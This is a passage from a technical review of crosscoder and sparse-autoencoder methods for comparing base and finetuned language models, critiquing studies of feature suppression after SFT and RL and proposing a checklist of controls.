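This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for the pair above. Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet were closely aligned with their counterparts in the base model, but a few thousand had a low or even negative correlation, roughly as many as were specific to either model. The norm ratio alone would have missed all of these poorly aligned features. They suspect that the finetuned model uses an old concept in a new way in these cases, but did not investigate. Some cases may be minor, since Mishra-Sharma and colleagues observed that shared features with a low cosine often respond to a single token in specific contexts.

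How much a low cosine means also depends on which models are compared. Many of the "shared" features in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* had a cosine near zero, but those models have different architectures, so their coordinates need not match. A finetuned model starts from the base model's weights, which makes a low cosine more informative. Even so, training might rotate many features together while the later layers adjust to match, in which case the low cosines would not reflect a meaningful change. An investigator can test for this by checking whether a single rotation accounts for most of the low cosines.

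Sinha and colleagues use both numbers to divide shared features into those that finetuning preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected. Their results show that the proportion of shared features is a poor guide to a model's performance. They trained three small models with six methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers, and the proportion was highest under KTO and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. Yet on MT-Bench, where another language model scores open-ended answers, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 6.33 before this training, 6.31 after KTO and 2.12 after ORPO. Many shared features had weakened after ORPO, which may explain part of the drop, but Sinha and colleagues did not intervene on those features to test whether they caused it.

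### Changes in when a feature fires

A crosscoder is poorly suited to detecting reuse where a feature keeps its direction but fires in new contexts, because the crosscoder uses a single strength $f_i$ for both models.

Suppose a feature has the same vector, of length 1, in both models. In the base model it fires on remarks about proofreading. In the finetuned model it also fires in the middle of calculations, to mark a step that needs checking. On a calculation, then, the finetuned model's activation contains the vector and the base model's does not. If the crosscoder gives the feature strength $f$, the squared errors add up to

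$$(1 - f)^2 + f^2$$

which is smallest at $f = 1/2$. The crosscoder would report the feature at half strength in both models, with a ratio of 0.5 and a cosine of 1. By every measure so far, finetuning has not touched it. The version in *Delta-Crosscoder* averages the two models' encodings, and would give the same half strength if each encoding matched its own model.

If the dictionary has room, training may instead assign a second feature to the calculations, with a decoder vector only for the finetuned model. The reused feature then looks new. The result is even more misleading if the finetuned model uses the feature only for calculations and no longer for proofreading. The crosscoder can fit this with one base-only feature and one finetuned-only feature, although the direction is the same in both models. An investigator would then count one suppressed feature and one new feature instead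 of one reused feature.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They drew features from a common pool and varied how often each fired in both models at once. The crosscoder represented features that seldom did so as model-specific, in similar numbers for each model. Real pairs of models had shown the same symmetry, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think changes of context plausibly explain part of it.

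One partial check is to compare the vector of each base-only feature with the vectors of all finetuned-only features. If a base-only and a finetuned-only vector point in nearly the same direction, the crosscoder may have split a single feature that shifted during finetuning. A dictionary trained on the base model alone allows a more direct check, because it can be run on each model separately.

A decoder vector's length also does not show how much the feature affects the output. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows models through pretraining, measures this effect separately by setting a feature to zero at each checkpoint and recording how the model's score for the correct completion changes. Some base-only features may not reflect any difference between the models, because a decoder norm of zero does not prove that a model lacks the feature (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders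 to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025).

### SFT and RL on the same problems

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, applied crosscoders directly to forgetting after SFT. They trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used worked solutions from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and kept only those with the right final answer. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. They then tested all the models on three mathematics benchmarks and five sets of general questions, with these results in percent:

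| Benchmark | 4B base | 4B SFT | 4B RL | 7B base | 7B SFT | 7B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME24 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME25 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
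| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

SFT improved performance on mathematics but did serious, uneven damage elsewhere. The 4B model lost 26.7 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and at most 1.6 on any other benchmark. The 7B model lost 47.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 7.5 on SciQ, with smaller losses on the rest. If SFT had broadly erased general knowledge, the two models would probably have failed in more similar ways.

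On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the 4B base model scored at chance, so the benchmark could not have shown a loss. Since the 7B base model got 77.6%, the smaller model may have had trouble with the format rather than with common sense. In that case, much of the 30-point gain from RL may have come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions. Shi and colleagues did not rescore the answers or change the format to test this.

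They describe the training data as identical, but the SFT and RL models shared only the problems. The SFT model imitated another model's solutions, while the RL model learned from its own. The learning rates also differed by a factor of 50, at $5\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RL. Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting at that SFT rate, which better settings removed. Any difference in features between the SFT and RL models could therefore come from the training method, the source of the solutions or the learning rate. An SFT run at a lower rate would have helped to separate these causes.

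### What the crosscoders found

Shi and colleagues trained one crosscoder on the base and SFT models and another on the base and RL models, using middle-layer activations and the half-and-half text mixture described above. In both comparisons, most features had a ratio near 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards 0 and 1. After SFT, a substantial number of features had ratios above 0.8, some close to 1, and a noticeable group had ratios near 0, whereas very few features had ratios near 0 or 1 after RL. The 7B model had more features with extreme ratios than the 4B model. The same contrast between SFT and RL appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned.

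The group near 0 is the evidence for suppression. Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT "suppresses or abandons a considerable portion" of the base model's features. Their results don't support a claim that strong, because they also describe strongly model-specific features as relatively rare and show the distribution without giving counts. They also did not compute the angle between each feature's two decoder vectors, so some of the shared features may have changed direction. Some reused features may also have been split in two, with one half in each tail. If SFT had moved many features to new contexts, we would expect both tails to be heavy.

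Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints per training run to follow the change over time, and trained a crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model. They then took the 50 features with the highest ratios at each checkpoint. In the SFT run, many of the same features stayed in the top 50 from early on, and later training mainly reordered them. In the RL run, adjacent checkpoints shared almost no top features until near the end. Shi and colleagues infer that the features are set early in SFT but keep changing during RL.

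Small errors in training the crosscoder would explain the RL result at least as well. If RL produces hardly any features with extreme ratios, many of its top 50 will barely differ from the rest, and such errors will reshuffle them. Shi and colleagues also don't explain how they matched features across the five crosscoders, though they point out that feature 2026 in one need not correspond to feature 2026 in another. Finally, the analysis follows only the features with the highest ratios, which are the finetuned-only ones. It suggests that SFT's new features appear early, but it doesn't show when the base-only features disappeared, which would require following the features with the 50 lowest ratios.

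### The three-model crosscoder

Two separate crosscoders can't show whether SFT and RL changed the same features. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a third crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together. It has one encoder term and one decoder per model, and its loss adds up three reconstruction errors and three decoder lengths. For each feature, they compute a model attribution score, which is a model's share of the total decoder length. For the SFT model it is

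$$\mathrm{MAS}_S = \frac{\lVert d^{S} \rVert}{\lVert d^{B} \rVert + \lVert d^{S} \rVert + \lVert d^{R} \rVert}$$

where $S$ and $R$ stand for the SFT and RL models. The three scores add up to 1. A feature that all three models share equally scores $1/3$ for each. One that both kinds of training introduced scores 0 for the base model and $1/2$ for each of the others.

The most interesting features for studying forgetting score about $1/2$ for the base model, 0 for the SFT model and $1/2$ for the RL model. Both trained models learned mathematics from the same problems, but only the SFT model dropped these features, so learning mathematics did not require dropping them. If lost features caused the forgetting, these are the first ones to check. Shi and colleagues report the distribution of each model's scores, but not how many features follow this pattern. They found many features strongly specific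 to the SFT model and far fewer strongly specific to the RL model, which agrees with the results from the pairwise crosscoders.

### The features tied to RL's generalization

Shi and colleagues also tried to find the features behind RL's better performance on the general benchmarks. For each of the five, they collected the questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model got wrong. They ran each model's activation at the last token of the prompt through that model's part of the encoder, and scored feature $k$ by the average difference in strength over this set of questions $\mathcal{G}$:

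$$\text{Score}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{G}}\left[f_k^{R}(x) - f_k^{B}(x)\right]$$

For each of the five benchmarks, Shi and colleagues kept the features that scored above 20% of the maximum. The lists overlapped heavily, by more than 80% for some pairs of benchmarks. Fifty features appeared on all five lists for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model, and they call these generalization-controlling features.

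This procedure would also pick up features unrelated to generalization. A feature that is stronger in the RL model on every prompt would score just as highly and appear on all five lists, as would a feature for which the crosscoder happened to learn larger encoder weights on the RL side. All five benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a feature involved in choosing among options could also appear on all five lists. Computing the same scores on questions that both models answered correctly would show which features are specific to RL's successes.

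The causal evidence comes from two interventions. Shi and colleagues set the chosen features to zero in the RL model and to a fixed high value of 3.0 in the base model. They repeated both interventions on LogiQA and PIQA, two benchmarks they had not used to find the features. The table gives the changes in percentage points and the score expected from random guessing.

| Benchmark | Guessing | 4B RL, features removed | 7B RL, features removed | 4B base, features raised | 7B base, features raised |
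|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | 20–25 | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | 25 | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | 25 | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | 50 | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

Every score changed in the predicted direction, but the choice of questions allowed almost no other result. Shi and colleagues scored the interventions only on questions that the RL model had answered correctly and the base model had not, so the RL model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%. Removing features from the RL model can only lower its score, and amplifying features in the base model can only raise its score, so any disturbance that changes some answers will appear to confirm the hypothesis.

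The guessing rates give a rough minimum for a meaningful increase. If raising the features only confused the base model until it answered at random, its score on a set of four-option questions would still rise from 0% to about 25%. Seven of the 14 increases are larger than the guessing rate, but none of those seven come from LogiQA or PIQA, the two benchmarks meant to show that the features work on unseen tasks.

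The base model's original answer was always wrong, so a slightly stricter comparison is with a model that abandons that answer and picks at random among the other options. It would be right a third of the time with four options and a quarter of the time with five. Only the 4B model's increase on CommonsenseQA and the 7B model's on SciQ beat this rate by more than ten points. The SciQ result, at 55.6%, is hard to explain by guessing, and is the paper's best support for the view that the base model already had the knowledge and did not use it.

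The model's answers to the selected questions may also be unusually easy to change. On HeadQA, the 4B RL model beat the base model by only one point overall. Unless the two models almost always agreed, RL must have lost nearly as many questions as it gained, and many of the gains were probably marginal enough that a small push in any direction could undo them. The paper doesn't give the number of questions in each set, and some sets may be small. For example, the 7B model's OpenBookQA figures are consistent with 7 and 4 questions out of 32, which would mean standard errors of about six or seven points.

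Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a control that intervenes on the same number of randomly chosen features, matched for strength. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, ran this control on a similar pair of models, Qwen3-4B and a version trained with GRPO on mathematics. They found no detectable difference between removing features that the crosscoder had marked as specific to one model and removing random features of matching size. Their result shows that a plausible set of crosscoder features can fail this test, but it doesn't refute Shi and colleagues, who chose features by activation and tested them on other tasks. Another simple improvement would be to score the interventions on every question in each benchmark, so that the scores also count answers that the base model had right and the intervention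 made wrong.

All of these interventions concern what RL added. Shi and colleagues changed no features in the SFT model, so their experiments don't show whether losing base-only features caused its lower scores on SciQ and CommonsenseQA. Large updates might have caused both the feature loss and the lower scores. One could test whether the loss lowered the scores by removing the base-only features from the base model to see whether it fails the same questions as the SFT model, or by adding them back to the SFT model to see whether its scores recover, using random features as a control each time. This test is only worth running on features that the base model really has and the finetuned model lacks, and a low norm ratio is not enough to establish that.

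## Checking that base-only features are real

A norm ratio near 0 means only that the crosscoder rebuilt the finetuned model's activations without that dictionary entry. The finetuned model may still have the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, describes two ways this kind of error arises and a test that detects both. They mainly compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and focused on chat-only features, which seem to exist only in the finetuned model, so their argument has to be reversed to apply to suppression.

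### How the sparsity penalty creates false differences

The standard crosscoder, known as an L1 crosscoder after its penalty, pays for every bit of decoder length. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 to the finetuned model's activations and a vector of length $c$, in the same direction, to the base model's. If the crosscoder rebuilds the base model's vector with length $x$, that vector adds

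$$(c - x)^2 + \lambda x$$

to the loss. The minimum is at $x = c - \lambda/2$, or at 0 if $c$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a vector of length 1 comes back with length 0.8, and a vector of length 0.15 does not come back at all. The feature then looks finetuned-only, although the base model has it at 15% of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The other fault is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature). It can occur when a concept has the same direction in both models and fires on many of the same tokens, but also fires on some tokens only in the base model and on others only in the finetuned model. A clean description needs three features, one for the common tokens and one for each model's extra tokens. An L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two. One fires wherever the concept is active in the base model,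 the other fires wherever it is active in the finetuned model, and both fire on the common tokens. The L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because it is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one base-only and one chat-only feature, whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, but in some of the others, the contexts overlapped heavily. A search for pairs won't catch every case, since several features can also represent a concept together.

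### Latent scaling

The test for both faults is a regression called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and asks how much of its vector is present in each model's activations on the tokens where it fires. For model $M$, either base or finetuned, the best-fitting multiple is

$$\beta_i^M = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\beta} \sum_x \lVert \beta f_i(x)\, d_i^F - a^M(x) \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\, d_i^F \cdot a^M(x)}{\lVert d_i^F \rVert^2 \sum_x f_i(x)^2}$$

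where $x$ runs over tokens. Suppose the vector has length 1 and the feature fires with strength 2 on one token and 1 on another. If the finetuned model's activations extend 2 and 1 along the vector, then $\beta_i^F = (2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1)/(4 + 1) = 1$. If the base model's extend 1 and 0.5, then $\beta_i^B = 0.5$.

The ratio $\nu_i = \beta_i^B / \beta_i^F$ is near 0 for a feature that the base model lacks and near 1 for a feature both models share. Here it is 0.5, so the base model has the feature at half strength, regardless of the decoder norms. Minder and colleagues use a ratio because overlap with other features can make $\beta_i^B$ positive even when the feature is absent.

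To find out which fault is responsible, they fit the vector to two parts of the activation separately. After complete shrinkage, the missing piece is in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the crosscoder did not rebuild. After decoupling, it is in the reconstruction, because other entries supplied it. The two fits give an error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ and a reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$. For the error ratio, they leave the tested feature out of the reconstruction so that its contribution ends up in the error.

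Most of the chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder failed this test. Some had error ratios of about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios in the range of ordinary shared features. Minder and colleagues saw the same pattern in two Llama models and in a smaller Gemma crosscoder that another group released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*.

### Replacing the penalty

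Their remedy is BatchTopK, which drops the length penalty and instead limits how many features can fire. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ strongest activations and sets the rest to zero, so each token gets $k$ features on average. Without the length penalty, training no longer pushes small but useful vectors to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because when both fire on the same token, they take up two of the $nk$ activations instead of one.

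On Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and about 100 active per token in both versions, the counts were:

| Type of feature | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

None of these rows include features with intermediate ratios. Minder and colleagues counted a feature as base-only if its vector in the chat model was less than a fifth as long as in the base model, which is a norm ratio below about 0.17 on the scale used above.

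They also tested whether the norm ratio picks out features that matter. They took the 3,176 most chat-specific features from each crosscoder, added half of them at a time to the base model's activations, and ran the modified activations through the chat model's remaining layers. With BatchTopK, the half with the most extreme ratios closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output over the first nine tokens tested, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the half with the less extreme ratios did slightly better. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the more chat-specific half did clearly better.

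BatchTopK is also biased, but towards shared features. It selects an entry that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, even if the second describes a real difference. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active features separately for each model, which removes this bias. They found more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and no more genuine chat-only features. The L1 count of 1,437 base-only features is therefore probably much too high, and the BatchTopK count of 5 may be too low.

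### The same faults in base-only features

Minder and colleagues left base-only features largely unexplored. But the L1 loss treats the two models identically, which suggests that both faults can also occur when the models' roles are swapped.

Complete shrinkage would then make a weakened feature look like a lost one. If SFT reduces a feature to 15% of its former strength, the crosscoder in the example above gives it no vector in the finetuned model. The difference matters for repair because amplifying a weak feature might restore it. Decoupling would make some reused features look suppressed. Both faults inflate the count of suppressed features. An SFT run that slightly weakens many features could therefore produce a long list of apparently suppressed features without removing any.

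Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, however, so the base model's vectors are more often the small ones that shrink to zero. This may inflate the chat-only count more than the base-only count. The opposite could happen in another pair of models, which is one more reason to normalise the activations first.

Latent scaling also works in reverse, with the base model's vector $d_i^B$ in place of $d_i^F$ and the ratio $\beta_i^F / \beta_i^B$. A value near 0 supports the base-only label, but the regression uses only tokens on which the crosscoder feature fires. If the finetuned model has moved the feature to new contexts, as in the proofreading example, the direction is missing on the old tokens, so the ratio is near 0 even though the finetuned model still uses the direction elsewhere. Searching for a finetuned-only twin is therefore worthwhile even when the ratio is near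 0.

### Stable features that may not matter

Fujisawa and Kondo found that a feature's reappearance when the crosscoder is retrained from a different random seed is weak evidence that the feature is real. The features that had no detectably larger effect than random ones in their ablation test, described earlier, had passed a check of this kind.

That test used only 100 paired examples, so it could have missed a moderate effect. If the two kinds of removal gave different outcomes on 20 of the 100 examples, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points, and the test would usually miss a true difference of five points. Other RL-trained models may have model-specific features that matter. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) reports a compact set of RL-specific features that mediate tool calling in Qwen2.5-3B.

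Fujisawa and Kondo also compared the base model with itself in two ways. When both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations, none of the 12 crosscoders they trained produced any model-specific features. When the two sides received activations from different halves of the text, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in the comparison with the RL-trained model, and these were about as stable across seeds. Because the model was the same on both sides, the difference in text alone had created these features.

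An investigator can make a milder version of this mistake by accident, for example by wrapping the finetuned model's prompts in a chat template and giving the base model plain text. Formatting strongly affects which features appear. In Gemma, 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only features fired mainly on the template's special tokens. The investigator should give both models the same tokens, even if one of them was never trained on the template.

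The comparisons of the base model with itself involve no finetuning, so their findings apply equally to SFT. The ablation result is less likely to apply, because Fujisawa and Kondo's finetuned model was trained with GRPO through LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A model trained this way may differ little from its base.

SFT seems to change a model's features more distinctly than GRPO does. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) listed the 10,000 strongest pairs of features that fire together in two layers of Qwen3-1.7B, then compared the lists before and after training. Two SFT runs with different seeds were 3.4–3.8% apart, while the SFT models were 5.7–6.2% from the base model. The GRPO models were about as far from the base model (3.4–3.9%) as from one another (3.5–3.9%). The SFT runs used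 LoRA, while the GRPO runs updated all the weights, so a small adapter doesn't necessarily mean a small change in features. However, the SFT data was only 900 examples of function calling, and reasoning data could have different effects.

A reproducible change may still not explain behaviour. When Chen, Le and colleagues intervened on the features whose connections had changed, the median effect was 3.5 times that of matched random features. But their test of whether this importance was specific to the training stage gave the opposite of the expected result at two of three settings and failed a quality check at the third. They therefore claim a change in structure but not in mechanism. Someone studying SFT should expect to find more real differences than Fujisawa and Kondo did, but still needs the random control they used.

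### Newer designs

Several newer dictionaries try to describe the differences between models better. The model-specific features of an L1 crosscoder fire about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for the dictionary's limited number of features. A shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, so a model-specific feature has to cover more material to reduce the error as much. Their crosscoder reserves about 10,000 of its 250,000 features as shared, with identical vectors in both models and only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty. These features capture much of what the models have in common, which makes the remaining model-specific features easier to interpret. However, the two models still had nearly equal numbers of model-specific features, so this design may still split features whose contexts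 changed.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduced the dedicated feature crosscoder to compare models of different architectures. It reserves part of the dictionary for each model, and a feature in the base model's part has a vector of exactly zero in the other model. On artificial data with known concepts, this design recovered more of the model-specific concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts, and others matched no concept. The trade-off may suit a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than a false alarm, but it is less useful for measuring how much SFT suppressed. The norm ratio of a reserved feature is also no longer evidence that it is model-specific, because the design fixes the ratio at 0 or 1 in advance.

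Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore score how exclusive a feature is to one model without using the crosscoder's norms. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate the feature's vector, and steer each model with its own version of the vector. A language model then rates how similarly the two models behave. If a base-only vector still has its old effect in the finetuned model, the later layers can still use it, and SFT has probably changed when the feature fires.

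*Delta-Crosscoder*, by Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, is designed for finetuning that changes very little. A small change contributes almost nothing to the total reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder can ignore it. They add a loss on the difference between the two models' activations,

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \lVert (a^F - a^B) - (W_{\text{dec}}^F - W_{\text{dec}}^B)\, f_\Delta \rVert^2$$

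where $f_\Delta$ is the list of feature strengths with all designated shared features set to zero. Only the other features can explain the difference. Part of the training text consists of answers written by each model, which both models then read, so that differences in behaviour show up more often.

Kassem and colleagues tested their method on ten models finetuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word. It found a feature that controlled the quirk in all ten, while the design with permanently shared features found one in six. The other four were misses, though Kassem and colleagues call them false positives. Their method does produce false positives in the usual sense, because in most cases only the top-ranked of three candidate features had a systematic effect. It did well in a comparison of two identical models, where every non-shared feature's ratio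 was between 0.492 and 0.506. Finetuning had added or strengthened all the target features, so the tests don't show how well the method finds features lost in finetuning.

A simpler option is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference alone. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses this form:

$$\Delta a = a^F - a^B, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\Delta a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \widehat{\Delta a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

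Anything the two models have in common cancels out before the dictionary is trained. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) found that this kind of dictionary recovered 88% of the difference in output between the Gemma base and chat models, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. The dictionary also found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder did.

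The difference between the two models' activations doesn't show whether SFT removed a feature or only weakened it. In both cases, the feature should appear as a vector pointing the opposite way. A drop in strength from 1.0 to 0.2 gives the same difference as a drop from 4.0 to 3.2, although the finetuned model keeps 20% of the feature's strength in the first case and 80% in the second. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to apply latent scaling to each model's activations separately.

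### A checklist

Latent scaling is a good place to start because it reuses an existing crosscoder. It took Minder and colleagues about six hours per crosscoder on one H100 GPU. Repeating the finetuning takes more compute, and the number of reruns limits how certain the result can be. Chen, Le and colleagues show that if the base model is treated as just another run, $k$ reruns can't give a p-value below $1/(k+1)$, so reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. They also found that changing the GPU architecture moved their measurements about as much as changing the seed, so the activations of both models should come from the same type of hardware.

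| Control | Result for a real base-only feature | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Train a crosscoder on the base model paired with itself, on identical text | All ratios stay near 0.5 | The training setup creates false differences |
| Give both models identical tokens on the same type of GPU | The feature's ratio stays near 0 | The inputs or hardware caused the difference |
| Fit the base vector to the finetuned model's reconstruction error | $\nu^\varepsilon$ is near 0 | SFT weakened the feature but did not remove it |
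| Fit the base vector to the finetuned model's reconstruction | $\nu^r$ is near 0 | Other dictionary entries carry the feature |
| Search the finetuned model's decoder for a vector in nearly the same direction | There is no close match | The crosscoder split the feature, or SFT moved it to new contexts |
| Retrain the crosscoder with BatchTopK | A matching base-only feature appears | The L1 penalty may have created it, or BatchTopK may have missed it |
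| Retrain the crosscoder with new seeds | The feature reappears | It depends on one training run of the crosscoder |
| Repeat the SFT with new seeds | The feature is missing each time | Its absence is an accident of one SFT run |
| Remove the feature from the base model, then remove random features of similar strength | The feature's removal does more harm to the lost ability | The feature may be real but unimportant for that ability |

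## Cross-checking with base-model dictionaries and attention-head circuits

A crosscoder's features depend on both models and on how it was trained to compare them. Two other methods avoid this dependence. One passes both models' activations through an SAE trained only on the base model. The other compares which attention heads the two models use for a task, without using features.

### One frozen dictionary for both models

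The investigator trains or downloads an SAE for the base model, freezes it, and runs the base and finetuned models on the same text. The SAE's encoder converts each model's activations into feature strengths. Each feature therefore has one fixed direction but a separate strength in each model, whereas in a crosscoder the two models share a single strength for each feature.

That makes a frozen dictionary better at detecting reuse in new contexts. In the proofreading example, the crosscoder assigned the feature half strength in both models during calculations. A frozen dictionary would assign it 0 in the base model and 1 in the finetuned one.

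A frozen base-model encoder is worse at detecting rotation. If finetuning rotates a feature by 60 degrees, the encoder still reads the old direction and gets only half the signal, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The feature looks weaker, although the finetuned model may represent it as strongly as before.

Chopra applied this method to Gemma 3 1B IT, which had already been instruction-tuned, so the results describe a further round of finetuning. The four tasks were MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (school mathematics), WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) and tool calling. The tool-calling run used 50 examples, and the others used 2,000 each. The table compares the base and finetuned models at the end of training, giving the cosine similarity first of their raw activations and then of their feature strengths in the largest dictionary.

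| Task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable raw activations hide a large change in features. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for MultiNLI at layer 22, without explaining the difference.)

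### Why the two similarities can differ so much

Suppose activations have three coordinates, and the first is about 10 on every token. On some token the base model's activation is $(10, 1, 0)$ and the finetuned model's is $(10, 0, 1)$. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{10 \cdot 10 + 1 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

Chopra's SAEs subtract a fixed vector before encoding. If that vector is $(10, 0, 0)$ and the dictionary has one feature for each remaining coordinate, the activations $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 1)$ have feature strengths $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with a similarity of 0. The activations looked nearly identical because they share a large first coordinate, although everything specific to this token had changed.

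But subtracting the same vector from the raw activations would also reduce their similarity to 0, without any dictionary. Chopra's raw similarities include the common component, so some of the gap in the table may come from this difference in measurement. Recomputing the raw similarities after subtracting the base model's average activation would show how much of the gap it explains.

Thresholds can exaggerate the gap further. These SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero when its strength is below a learned threshold. For example, if two features have strengths $(1, 0.55)$ in the base model and $(1, 0.45)$ in the finetuned one, the similarity between the two vectors is 0.997. With a threshold of 0.5, the second feature drops to zero in the finetuned model and the similarity falls to 0.88, so finetuning appears to have switched off a feature that it only slightly weakened.

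A useful control would be to add random noise of the same length as the finetuning change to the base model's activations, then encode the result. If the noise lowers feature similarity about as much as finetuning does, the low similarity is weak evidence about which features SFT targeted.

### Which features moved

To find out what finetuning had changed, Chopra subtracted the base model's activations from the finetuned model's and split the differences into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variance each explained. For MultiNLI, the first direction explained 78.7% at layer 7 but only 32.6% at layer 22. For GSM8K, the figures were 68.0% and 17.2%. In both cases, the changes were more concentrated in a single direction at layer 7 than at layer 22.

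Chopra then moved base-model activations one standard deviation along each direction and counted the features that switched on or off. This count measures how sensitive the features are to a push in that direction. Counting the features that finetuning itself switched would require comparing the two models' feature strengths token by token. The total also counts features switching on and off equally, so it doesn't measure suppression. Because Chopra subtracted the average difference before finding the directions, a feature that weakened by the same amount on every token would not show up.

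Chopra's most striking claim is that finetuning disturbs features unrelated to the task. At layer 22, features related to computer code made up 5 of the 20 flipped features examined for GSM8K (25%) and 4 of the 10 for MultiNLI (40%), though neither task involves programming. These samples are tiny because Chopra looked up only the ten most frequently flipped features for each direction that caused unusually many flips. A language model then sorted the features into categories using short, automatically generated descriptions. Without knowing what share of the whole dictionary relates to code, we can't tell whether 25% is high.

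The same procedure undermines the claim that safety training mainly affects early layers. Chopra reports 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for WildJailbreak, but these totals are just ten times the number of directions selected, three at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

### Checking that the dictionary still fits

A frozen dictionary is only informative if it can still reconstruct the finetuned model's activations. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

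$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_x \lVert a(x) - \hat a(x) \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert a(x) - \bar a \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation. It is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than always guessing the average. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports values above 1 after standard finetuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At that point a change in feature strengths may only mean that the dictionary no longer fits. Chopra does not report this check.

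The fit seems much better for ordinary chat models. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the corresponding chat models. Switching from web text to chat text raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2–3%.

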